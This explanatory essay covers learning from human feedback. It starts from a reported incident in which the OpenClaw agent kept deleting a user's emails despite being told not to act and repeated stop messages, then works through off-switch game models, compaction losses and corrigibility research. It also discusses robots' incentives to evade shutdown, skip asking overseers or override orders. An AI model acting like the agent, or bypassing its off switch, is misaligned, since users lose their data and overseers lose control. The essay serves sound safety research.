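# Learning from Human Feedback Between "Go Ahead" and "Switch Off"

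## A running AI system and the replies a person can give it

Learning from human feedback is the part of machine learning in which a system's behaviour changes in response to what people say or do about it. The two simplest replies a person can give are to let the system carry on and to switch it off. Much of what people do with a machine lies between these. They say "no, don't do that", push a robot's arm aside, take the wheel, mark an answer as poor, or explain what they had wanted. Such replies are intermediate feedback, which leaves the system running and carries information about what it did or should do instead, whereas an off signal only ends the system's activity.

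### Summer Yue's inbox

In a widely reported case from February 2026, a user gave both kinds of reply to OpenClaw within a few minutes. OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is an open-source AI agent, a program in which a language model issues commands as well as text. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it runs on the user's own computer, can manage her mail and calendar, and acts without waiting for a prompt.

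Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used the OpenClaw agent for weeks on a small test inbox. She then pointed it at her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails. Screenshots transcribed by Willison (2026) show Yue asking what is going on at 6:00 pm, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent keeps issuing commands between her messages, one of them under the comment "Nuclear option". She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

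This account comes entirely from Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer (2026) raised the possibility that none of it was real. Her explanation of the cause can at least be tested. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation nears that limit, OpenClaw replaces the older turns with a summary and keeps the recent messages intact, according to its *Compaction*. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she believes the summary left out her instruction.

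Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with a different model, a mock mailbox and the same kind of rule. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message to continue that did not authorise any deletion, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the rule. Yue's diagnosis is therefore a credible account of how the deleting began.

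It does not explain why the deleting went on, because her objections were only minutes old and a summary of older turns should not have removed them. The more likely cause is how OpenClaw sorted incoming messages. Ordinary code, separate from the language model, compared each message with a short list of reserved words and aborted the run if it found a match. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to that code, shows that the list had been "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", and that each word worked only as the whole message. An X user told Yue that a bare "stop" would have ended the run, and the code supports this. She never sent the word alone, so her longer messages would have gone to the model as ordinary conversation.

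A setting determines when the model reads such a message. OpenClaw's current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, lists four options. By default, a message that arrives mid-run steers the run at the model's next step. A user can instead have messages wait until the run is over, singly or in a batch, or have any new message abort the run and start a new one. In a case like Yue's, an objection that waits for the end of the run arrives after the last email is gone. Her posts don't make clear how her copy handled the three messages.

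The developers soon added fourteen phrases to the list, two of which match Yue's second and third messages word for word. The test they wrote alongside this change still required that the agent not stop at "do not do that". According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), version 2026.2.24 then made that phrase a stop trigger too. The release feed (OpenClaw, 2026) dates this version to 25 February, two days after Yue's posts. Stopping at "do not do that" is probably the right default in an emergency, but a user who means "leave that folder alone and carry on with the rest" now has to use other words.

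### From approval to the off switch

The replies available to someone in Yue's position can be ranked by how much control over the next step each one takes away from the system.

1. She approves: "Yes, delete those ten." OpenClaw has a formal version of this for commands that need permission. OpenClaw's *slash commands* gives the possible answers as allow-once, allow-always and deny, so even a yes comes in a narrow and a wide form.
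2. She objects: "Do not do that", or the deny command. One act is off the table, and the choice of what to do next stays with the agent.
3. She objects and indicates what to do instead: "Don't delete anything, show me the list first." This is a correction. A later version of OpenClaw's *slash commands* includes a steer command that sends such a message to a running sub-agent (a helper that handles part of the job), in the middle of its run where possible.
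4. She takes over and sorts the mail herself. The agent is still on and may be able to observe what she does. With a robot or a car, this is the moment when the person grabs the arm or the wheel.
5. She switches the agent off.

Objecting, correcting and taking over are all intermediate feedback. Explicit approval also counts if it gives the system information about a particular act, since silence gives hardly any.

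Replies further down this list give the person more control, but they don't always give the agent more information about what the person wants. When Yue killed the processes, she stopped the agent completely but told it almost nothing about her wishes, since she would have done the same if it had been deleting the wrong emails, deleting the right ones too early, or jamming the computer. She wanted the agent to give her a plan, get her approval, and then delete the emails, and killing the processes could not convey that. The off-switch game, a small mathematical model of a machine that can let a person shut it down, includes only this reply and its alternative, "go ahead".

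### How bad, and what instead

A person's replies to a running AI system differ in strength, meaning how bad (or good) the person finds what the system did, and in content, meaning what they indicate the system should have done. Strength can be placed on a line, with "go ahead" at +1, "switch off" at −1 and a mild complaint somewhere around −0.3. Content can't be placed on a line because replies such as "archive instead of deleting" and "ask me first" have no order.

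Yue's three messages became more forceful but, if anything, less specific. "Do not do that" at least refers to a particular act, while "STOP OPENCLAW" covers everything the system was doing. A calm "show me the list first" would have been far more useful to a system able to act on it.

Engineers who train on users' replies have to handle evaluative and directive signals separately. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system for agents of this type that draws both signals from whatever the user writes next. For the evaluative signal, a second model rates the agent's action +1, −1 or 0 based on the user's reply. It does this several times, and the majority rating becomes the score. For the directive signal, the same model first checks whether the reply contains a usable correction and, if so, condenses it into a short hint about what the answer should have been.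 For example, "thanks, looks good" provides a clear score but no hint, while a reply saying that the agent should have checked the file first provides both.

Nearly every reply therefore gives some measure of strength, but only some give content. The measure is also crude, because there are only three possible votes. "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" would presumably both be scored −1, so the score would not record whatever Yue added by shouting.

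### Where a reply takes effect

A reply can change what the system is doing now, what text it will get as input later, or what it has learned. When people say they "told" a system something, they don't distinguish between these effects.

The first is the current action. If Yue had sent only "stop", the code would have ended the run and changed nothing else. The same agent with the same instructions could have started deleting again the next morning. Similarly, blocking a single command prevents it from running but doesn't necessarily change what the agent chooses to do next.

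The second is stored text. An objection typed into the chat becomes part of the context, which the model rereads before each step, so it can influence every step while it remains there. Compaction replaces the context with a summary, which drops some kinds of instructions more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, containing 269 instructions. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. The proposed reason is that an agent can recover the goal by rereading its half-finished files, whereas a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. The sample is small, and language models did the extracting and judging, but a sixfold gap is hard to explain as noise.

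The overall rate of loss is less certain. In those sessions the summaries kept 81% of the instructions. In the mock-inbox paper, the compaction methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17% on average. Those tests used mostly smaller models and put a single rule at the start of a very long history, often one assembled from unrelated conversations. A user's own rate probably depends heavily on the model and the length of the session.

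A file is a more durable kind of stored text. After the incident, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent replied that it did, that it had violated the rule, and that it had now written a "hard rule" into a file named MEMORY.md: show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute. Her question had just restated the rule, so the agent's claim to remember it is poor evidence that the model had the original instruction in view while it was deleting. The agent also widened the rule from her inbox to messages, calendar and "anything external", which raises the question of how far a rule drawn from one objection should reach. The agent wrote the rule in response to her written complaint, whereas killing the processes had produced no rule.

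According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, text in MEMORY.md effectively survives compaction. But OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026) says the program loads the file only in the user's main private session and never in group chats. The model may also fail to follow a rule that is in its context. When the experimenters with the mock inbox restated the rule straight after compaction, unapproved deletions fell from 30 sessions in 100 to 13, which is still a lot for an instruction the agent had just received.

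The third place is the learned part of the system, which takes three terms to describe. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a system chooses its next action or word. Given Yue's request and a page of emails, one policy might show her a list nine times out of ten and otherwise start deleting. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run of a task. In one trajectory, the system might open the inbox, read twenty emails, show a list, wait for a yes, and delete ten. A reward function gives each course of action a number, which is higher for what the person wants more. It might give +1 to that trajectory and −1 to the same one without waiting for the yes.

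In reinforcement learning, the system produces many trajectories, the reward function scores them, and a training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring trajectories more likely. After enough runs in which skipping the wait scores −1, the agent waits. Nobody knows how to write a reward function for a well-kept inbox, so engineers often train a reward model, a second network that estimates the reward from what people say and do. Given a deletion and the reply "Do not do that", it should return a low number.

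Only a change in the third place, to the policy or to the estimate of the reward, is training in the strict sense. If someone erases the conversation and the memory file and sets the same task again, any difference that remains in the system's behavior is what it has learned. As far as Yue's posts show, her agent acquired a note but did not learn anything by this test.

Storing a user's feedback as a note may be good enough, without training the model on it. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang and colleagues compared their training method with two products that store what users have said and feed it back to the model as text. Language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with an unstated preference, such as no bold type or warmer comments. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the agent's first answer suited the user three sessions in a row. When all three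 users shared one model, training took 10.3 sessions on average, against 14.5 and 14.9 for the two products. When each user had a separate model, training had almost no advantage on average (15.0 sessions, against 15.1 for both products), and for the student the notes were clearly quicker (13.4 sessions for the better product, against 19.2 for training).

The users in this comparison were simulated, and their small stylistic preferences are very different from a rule against deleting someone's mail. Still, the comparison suggests that speed is a weak reason to prefer training for a single user. A better reason is that trained weights take up no room in the context window, so a rule learned through training can't be lost when the context is summarized. The disadvantage is that Yue can't read the rule and cross it out in a neural network, as she can in MEMORY.md.

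## The off switch as the smallest set of replies

Summer Yue wanted her agent to show her a list and wait for an answer. A machine pursuing a goal may have no reason to wait. The answer could be "no", and a machine that is off achieves very little, so almost any fixed goal gives a capable machine an incentive to get round its off switch, even if nobody has programmed it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with the opposite incentive, which aims at whatever the person wants but is unsure what that is. It has a reason to let the person switch it off, because the person's reaching for the switch is evidence that its plan was bad.

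### One plan, two answers

In the off-switch game, a robot has a plan that is worth U to a person. She knows U, while the robot knows only how probable each value of U is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by adding a first move in which Nature draws U at random. The robot then has three options:

1. It acts at once, bypassing the person. This is worth U.
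2. It switches itself off. This is worth 0.
3. It announces the plan and waits. The person either allows the plan, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

The zero is a reference point, so U measures how much better or worse the plan is than having the robot off. Both players receive the same payoff, and the robot gets nothing extra for staying on.

Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, and let E stand for the average over the robot's uncertainty. Waiting is then worth E[πU]. A robot that doesn't wait will act if the plan looks good on average and switch itself off if it looks bad, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to wait is the difference:

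Δ = E[πU] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ subtracts the larger of two numbers, so it equals the smaller of two differences. These are E[−U(1 − π)], the gain from waiting instead of acting, and E[πU], the gain from waiting instead of switching off. The first gain comes from the bad plans she stops, and the second comes from the good plans she allows.

In the game, a rational person allows a plan exactly when U is at least 0. The first quantity is then the average harm she prevents, and the second is the average benefit she lets through. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the other two options (Theorem 1 of the paper). It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

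Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inbox agent plans to delete a batch of old emails. The plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4 the batch contains something the person needs, and the plan is worth −20. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a yes or no, the person allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Δ is 6 − 0 = 6.

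An agent that is nearly certain the plan is good still has an incentive to wait, but a small one. If it is 95% sure, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting 9.5, so Δ is 1. At 99%, Δ is 0.2.

All of this depends on the link between her answer and U. Suppose the robot treats her as a random event that lets plans through with a fixed probability p, whatever they are worth. Waiting is then worth p × E[U], which is never more than the value of the better option, acting or switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot has to be able to distinguish a person at the switch from a random event such as a lightning strike.

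### A person who makes mistakes

A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the answer. If U is positive, Δ = −U(1 − π), so waiting loses something whenever she might stop the plan. If U is negative, Δ = πU, so waiting loses something whenever she might let the plan through. In both cases the best Δ can do is reach zero, and it does so only if she never errs. (The paper prints these two expressions against the opposite signs of U. Read that way, Δ could never be negative, which would contradict the corollary they are there to prove.)

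Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so offering the toddler a big red button would be irresponsible.

Most people fall somewhere between the toddler and the rational person. The standard model of them is "noisy rationality", in which a person mostly gets important choices right and slips on the ones that hardly matter:

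π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

Here β is the rationality parameter. When β is 0, she answers at random, and when it is high, she is nearly perfect. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the inverse scale, on which 0 means rational.) With β = 0.2 in the inbox example, she allows the good plan 88% of the time and the bad one about 2% of the time, and waiting is worth 5.1 instead of 6. With β = 0, waiting is worth −1, so the agent does better to switch itself off.

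Theorem 2 gives the general formula when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a normal variable, E[Uπ] equals μE[π] + σ²E[π′], where π′ is the slope of π: how much likelier she is to allow a plan when it gets slightly better. Now subtract max(μ, 0). If μ is positive, what remains of the μ terms is −μ times the probability that she stops the plan. If μ is negative, it is −|μ| times the probability that she allows it. Either way she has overruled what the robot would have done alone, so

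Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(she overrules the robot)

The first term is what the robot gains because she tends to overrule bad plans and not good ones. The second is what it would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. If the person decides at random, the slope is zero and Δ is −|μ|/2. If she never makes a mistake and the mean is 10, Δ is 0.83 when σ is 10 but only 0.04 when σ is 5. A robot that is fairly sure of its plan's value therefore gains very little by waiting for her, and a little human error is enough to remove that gain.

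Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy hint of what its customer wants. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait, but also made it less useful. The loss in usefulness was greater when the robot had more plans to choose from.

### Adding a third reply

Neither answer in this game tells the robot what else it could have done. If the person can also say "archive them instead", and archiving is worth +8 when deletion would be bad, then waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, up from 6.

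Two more recent models include replies of this kind. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), a person who steps in picks the best option from all the available actions and "off". The off switch is the special case in which she may pick only the proposed action or "off". *The Oversight Game* (2025) recovers the off-switch game similarly, by limiting the overseer to permission or shutdown. Two replies are the minimum, because someone who can give only one reply conveys nothing by giving it.

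The extra content can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If she approves with probability 0.6 and objects with probability 0.4, her yes or no carries 0.97 bits on average. If she also names the right one of four equally likely alternatives to deletion whenever she objects, each objection carries two more bits, which raises the average to 1.77 bits.

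The third reply adds more than information. If archiving is the only possible alternative, the agent learns nothing from "archive them instead" that it couldn't have worked out from "no". The extra 3.2 comes entirely from her being able to redirect the agent when she could otherwise refuse only by ending its activity. With four alternatives, the agent needs the information. If it heard a bare "no" and guessed among the four, it would be right a quarter of the time. If a wrong guess loses 20, guessing is worth 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 20 = −13, so the agent should stop instead.

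Adding replies can never lower the value of waiting, provided that the person is rational, that replying is no burden to her and that the robot understands her. In any given situation, she picks the reply that leads to the outcome she values most. If a larger set of replies contains every reply in a smaller one, its best reply is at least as good. This is true in every situation, so it is true on average. The values of acting alone and switching off don't change, so the robot's incentive to wait can't fall either.

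Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for messages in both directions in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. A person and a robot can do at least as well with many possible messages as with few, because they can ignore the extra ones. The theorem concerns the best possible pair of policies, which assumes a good deal of coordination.

### When the robot misreads the correction

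Of the three premises, understanding is the hardest to satisfy when the human sends corrections. Suppose the inbox agent has probability m of misreading "archive them instead" and doing something worth −20. If deletion is bad, correcting the agent is then worth 8(1 − m) − 20m = 8 − 28m, while switching it off is worth 0. Correcting is better than switching off only if m is below 2/7, or about 29%. If a misreading were worth −200, the limit would fall to just under 4%.

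A person who knows m loses nothing by having the extra reply, because she can correct the agent when m is low and switch it off when m is high. The extra reply can hurt her only if she doesn't know m. For example, if the agent misreads half of her corrections and she keeps giving them, waiting is worth 9.2 − 11.2 × 0.5 = 3.6, less than the 6 she would get if she could only answer yes or no.

Adding new replies can also make old ones ambiguous, as happened when "do not do that" became a stop phrase in OpenClaw. The proof does not cover such cases because it assumes that every old reply keeps its meaning.

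One remedy is for the agent to repeat what it has understood and wait again. The corrected plan then becomes the subject of a new off-switch game. If the agent has misread her, she says no, and the mistake loses 0 instead of 20. The correction is then worth 8(1 − m), which is never less than the value of switching off, as long as the agent reliably understands a yes or no and a second question is little burden. None of the papers on the game analyses this procedure, but the arithmetic is the same.

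The off switch is an extreme case of human feedback in three ways. It offers only two replies, which is the minimum. Pressing it rejects the plan without showing what would have been better, and it ends everything the system is doing. Ending everything can work against the person. If a car is driving badly on a motorway, cutting the power may be worse than letting it go on. In that case U is positive, and the rational answer in the game is to allow the bad driving. A third reply, such as "Pull over at the next exit", would help her a great deal.

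### Orders, and a wrong picture of the person

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot should often defer less when it receives orders such as "archive them", even though these have more content than a yes or no. In their model, the person orders an action in each round, and the robot infers what she cares about from all her orders so far. It then does whatever is best on that estimate, even if she ordered something else. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is rational. If she makes mistakes, a robot that has learned her preferences can serve her better than one that follows her orders.

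In their simulations, with ten possible actions and ten features that the person might care about, the robot at first follows nearly every order but eventually follows only the ones that are right.

This follows from the same logic as Theorem 2. The robot defers because it is uncertain, and orders reduce that uncertainty. Richer replies presumably reduce it faster, because the robot learns more from each one. A richer set of replies therefore gives the robot more reason to wait in a single exchange, but can weaken that reason over many exchanges.

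This is harmless if the robot's model of the person is accurate. Milli and colleagues also tested robots with the wrong list of features. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than one that obeyed blindly. A robot that lacked features the person cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. More orders don't fix this. If an inbox agent represents an email's age and sender but not whether a lawsuit is pending, it won't learn to keep emails because of the lawsuit, however many times the person objects, because it will attribute the objections to age and sender.

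Orders help reveal that features are missing from the robot's list. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders and check how many of them, each taken alone, could be explained by some weighting of its features. If no weighting could explain some of the orders, the robot treated its list as incomplete and kept obeying. With features missing, this robot did better than one without the check, and with the full list it did just as well. A bare yes or no would probably be much less useful here, since some weighting can explain almost any single "no", while an order picks out one action from ten and is harder to explain.

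### Costly questions and repeated rounds

The original game has only one round, and feedback is free. Freedman and Gleave (2022) relaxed both assumptions, and Garber and colleagues credit them with showing that the main results hold only if feedback is free.

In the inbox example, suppose each question lowers the person's payoff by 0.5 through lost time and irritation. An agent that is 95% sure should still ask, since Δ is 1. At 99% it should go ahead, since Δ is 0.2, and letting her name an alternative raises that only to 0.28. A reply that covers many cases at once would help, such as "never delete anything from my accountant, and don't ask me about newsletters". She gives it once, and it answers a hundred later questions if the agent applies it to the right ones.

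Repetition causes a different problem if "off" is permanent, because the person can't reject one proposal without losing all the agent's later work. Suppose the agent will work for 100 days and can either delete her emails, which is worth −20 a day to her, or archive them, which is worth 8 a day. It doesn't know which she prefers, and on the first day it proposes deletion. If she says "off", she gives up 99 days of archiving, worth 792 in total. If she says "yes", she keeps the agent but loses some emails and teaches it that she likes deletion.

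The agent also has a bad incentive if it can choose whether to comply. It learns from "off" that deletion is bad but learns nothing about its other plans, one of which might be worth a lot to her. If it maximises what she gets over the 100 days, it has a reason to ignore the instruction and propose something else tomorrow.

Intermediate feedback fixes this almost completely. With a third reply, "not that, but stay on", she can reject deletion without losing the agent. The third reply also makes "off" clearer. If she says "off" when she could have said "not that", the agent can infer that she wants nothing further from it, so it has no reason to stay on. This still assumes that she chooses sensibly between the two, and Yue's messages suggest that people in a hurry may not.

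### When the robot knows something she doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. But an agent that has just read 10,000 emails or a codebase knows things its supervisor doesn't. Garber and colleagues show that this alone can make acting without asking the agent's best choice, even when the person is rational, replying takes no time or effort, and both share the same payoff.

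In their example, an agent has code for deleting some files. The person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person has to answer without knowing the type of code. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she says no, and +2 on version 2.0, so she says yes. The average payoff is then 1. Under the best pair of policies, the agent runs legacy code without asking, which happens half of the time, and asks only about modern code. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

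Letting the person attach a condition to her reply would fix this. On version 1.0 she could say "run it only if it's legacy code", and on version 2.0 "only if it's modern". The agent could then ask every time, and the result would be (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, the most that the table allows. Garber and colleagues don't include conditional replies, but this result is consistent with what they prove about messages sent beforehand. They show that if the agent can tell the person everything it has observed, it always waits for her in at least one optimal arrangement, whereas if she can tell the agent everything she has observed, at least one optimal arrangement has it never wait.

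In between, adding messages can make the agent wait more or less often, though it never lowers the payoff. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which giving the agent one extra message takes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. In another, giving the person fewer messages makes the agent wait less. The proof that more replies can't hurt is about the payoff, and once each side has private knowledge, it no longer guarantees that the agent will give the person the chance to switch it off.

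Tong describes a case in which a robot could ask its operator for approval but has no reason to. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. It has detected that a bracket is about to give way, so the grab is worth −840 to the operator. She can't see the bracket. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30% and values a safe grab at 430, so the plan's expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. If she doesn't treat the robot's question as a warning, she will say yes. The robot can predict this, and asking carries a penalty of 100, so it doesn't ask and the stack comes down.

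Tong's remedy is for the robot to ask only when something is wrong. If both sides understand this, the question itself warns the operator, and she stops the grab. But Tong's own rule for when the operator steps in suggests that a richer set of replies would help too. She steps in when some alternative looks better to her than +49, and "off", at 0, doesn't. Suppose she could order a slow retrieval worth 200 whatever the state of the bracket. She would choose it whenever the robot asked, even if she knew nothing about the hazard. Tong gives only a 50% chance that the operator is of this type, the other type being happy with the fast grab regardless. Even so, asking about a broken bracket would gain 0.5 × (200 + 840) − 100 = 420 on average, which would give the robot a good reason to ask.

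### Answers that mislead

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether the value of learning means that a robot will defer. In his example, a robot named Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

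Suppose that, with probability ε, her answer is the opposite of what she wants, because of a bad line, a lie or self-deception. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, since a false "no" loses an average of 45 in the 90% of cases where she would like the hotel, and a false "yes" loses an average of 5 in the rest. If ε is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared the value of waiting to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision foreseeably worse. Neth points out that the theorem still holds for Rob. It concerns an agent that chooses freely after hearing the answer, whereas deferring binds Rob to what Alice says. With ε at 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said if he were free to choose.

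In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. They noted that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide. A large store of past corrections is such a source.

Richer replies can help against misleading answers if they make errors rarer. Suppose ε is 5% and Rob asks three times and goes with the majority. If the errors are independent, the error rate falls to 0.7% and deferring is worth 40.2, but that is only 0.2 more than booking outright, and it takes three questions. Repetition also doesn't help with someone who is deceiving herself, because she will give the same wrong answer each time. A reply that includes a reason would probably help more, because noise can turn a "yes" into a "no" but is unlikely to produce "no, I'm staying with my sister".

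Neth's other objection concerns agents that don't value learning. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its probabilities correctly. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst case, and an agent following one of them may turn down free information because it could be misleading. An agent that doubts its own updating may do the same, and Neth thinks such doubts are realistic because exact updating is computationally intractable. Richer replies don't solve this problem, because they give the agent more of the information it has reason to avoid, and long explanations are harder to process correctly than a yes or no.

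The usual objection to Neth would be that 1.2% is a very strict standard and that an agent that nearly always defers is good enough. He replies that a single failure could be irreversible and that misleading answers are common. A bigger worry for designers is that whether Rob defers now depends on Rob's starting probabilities. The game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from specifying the person's preferences correctly, but specifying the right starting probabilities over those preferences is probably just as hard.

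### A switch that needs no interpretation

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers what happens when designers make a mistake in the robot's reward function. The off-switch game is a type of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, in which a robot and a person share a goal that only the person knows. In Carey's example, the robot can take a risky action, worth 2 or −50 depending on what the person wants, or a safe one worth 1. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function has a sign error that makes it score the −50 as +54. In half of those cases, or 5% overall, the person would hate the risky action, but the robot takes it whatever she says. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average payoff. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however she responds.

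The person in this example can already recommend any action she likes, so a wider choice of replies would make no difference. Adding a shutdown command helps only if the robot is hard-coded to obey it, rather than weighing it like any other evidence. She can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else, which raises the average to 0.9.

The off switch differs in kind from other replies because it does not depend on the system interpreting it correctly. To follow "archive them instead", a system has to work out what "them" refers to and what she means by archiving, using the same model that produced the bad plan. An error in that model can defeat every correction she gives, but a power cut still works. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module, with code simple enough to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system were badly wrong.

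OpenClaw's list of stop words is a crude off switch. As Yue found, someone still has to decide in advance what counts as pressing it. A physical button avoids this problem but works only if the person can reach it.

In the game itself, by contrast, the robot leaves its off switch working because it treats a press as evidence about U. Every failure described above happens because the robot misreads that evidence or because an assumption behind its reading is false. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which such a robot would obey a shutdown request, including that it has learned from its observations what the person values and that it knows everything she has observed. The paper notes that these conditions hold only in restricted circumstances.

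Carey shows that hard-coding also fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which the shutdown command never applies. A faulty robot will take that route, and the average is negative again. Rewarding the robot for being shut down doesn't solve this, because a large enough reward makes even a sound robot prefer to be off. As a third approach, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds separate terms to the agent's objective for keeping the switch working and for avoiding first steps that permanently remove later options. Obeying "off" then no longer has to follow from uncertainty about what the person wants. Research on safe interruptibility studies whether being stopped distorts what a system later learns.

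Together, the game and the criticisms of it support designing an agent like Yue's to accept both detailed replies and a stop command. Corrections, conditions and "not that, but stay on" are more useful than a bare "no" whenever the agent understands them, and they let the person express ordinary disagreements without using the switch. The stop command should run outside the model, because she will need it most when the model has misunderstood everything else she said.

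## How an objection becomes evidence about what the person wants

A robot can obey "stop" or "go round" without learning anything from it. To learn, it has to connect the reply to a reward function. This is awkward because a reward function scores the robot's actions, while pressing a button or saying a sentence is the person's action. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a general way to do this in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat each reply as a choice from a set of possible replies and assume that the person tends to choose one that leads the robot to behave better. They call such a reply a reward-rational choice.

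### Four steps from a reply to a belief

1. List the choice set, which contains every reply the person could have given, including those she did not give. Sometimes the robot shows her the options, for example two routes to compare. More often the set is implicit. Nobody hands her a menu when she reaches for the off switch, but she could have left it alone.
2. Ground each reply. Grounding maps a reply to the behaviour it asks for, so that a reward function can score it. Switching the robot off, for example, corresponds to the trajectory in which it does what it has done so far and then stays where it is.
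3. Model the choice. If r is a candidate reward function, c a reply and ψ(c) the trajectory that c grounds in, the probability that she gives this reply is

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every reply c′ in the choice set. If a reply grounds in several trajectories, their average reward takes the place of r(ψ(c)).

4. Update the belief by Bayes' rule. The robot multiplies its earlier probability for each reward function by P(c | r), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

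With two replies, one worth U and the other worth 0, the formula in step 3 is the model of a fallible person from the off-switch game. The other kinds of reply differ only in what goes into the first two steps:

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Switch off, or do nothing | Off: the robot stays where it is for the rest of the run. Nothing: it carries on as planned |
| Reward and punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did. −1: what the person had expected it to do |
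| Correction by hand | Every displacement she could have given the robot | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Language | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | All trajectories that fit the instruction, each equally likely |

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form as the most random pattern of choice with a given average shortfall from the best choice. If that average is all we know about the person's choices, using the exponential form adds no further assumption about her. Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β. This makes the formula a reasonable default, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

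The table's two columns are not enough for some kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same scheme to six kinds, including numerical ratings. Whatever number a person gives, the rating grounds in the trajectory she rated. The formula alone would therefore make every number equally likely, so the robot also needs a model of how people turn a trajectory's quality into a number.

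### A robot about to cross a rug

The following example uses invented numbers. A robot on an errand is about to cross a rug, and it considers three possibilities equally likely. In A, the rug is harmless. In B, the rug matters to the person. In C, she doesn't want the errand done at all. The rewards are:

| | Cross the rug | Go round | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the rug is harmless | 2 | 1 | 0 |
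| B: the rug matters | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C: the errand is unwanted | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Let β be 2, and suppose first that she can only press "off" or stay silent. The grounding maps silence to crossing and "off" to stopping. If A is true, she presses "off" with probability 1 / (1 + e⁴), or about 0.02, because stopping would give up a reward of 2. If B or C is true, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If she presses "off", the robot's belief becomes 0.01 for A and 0.495 each for B and C.

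The robot has learned not to cross the rug, but it still can't tell whether to go round or give up the errand. Stopping is better than crossing by the same amount in B and C, so the two stay equally likely no matter how many times she presses the switch.

Now suppose that she can also say "go round". The same formula with three replies gives:

| Replies open to her | Her reply | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
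| Off, silence | Off | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Off, silence, "go round" | "Go round" | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Off, silence, "go round" | Off | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.86 |

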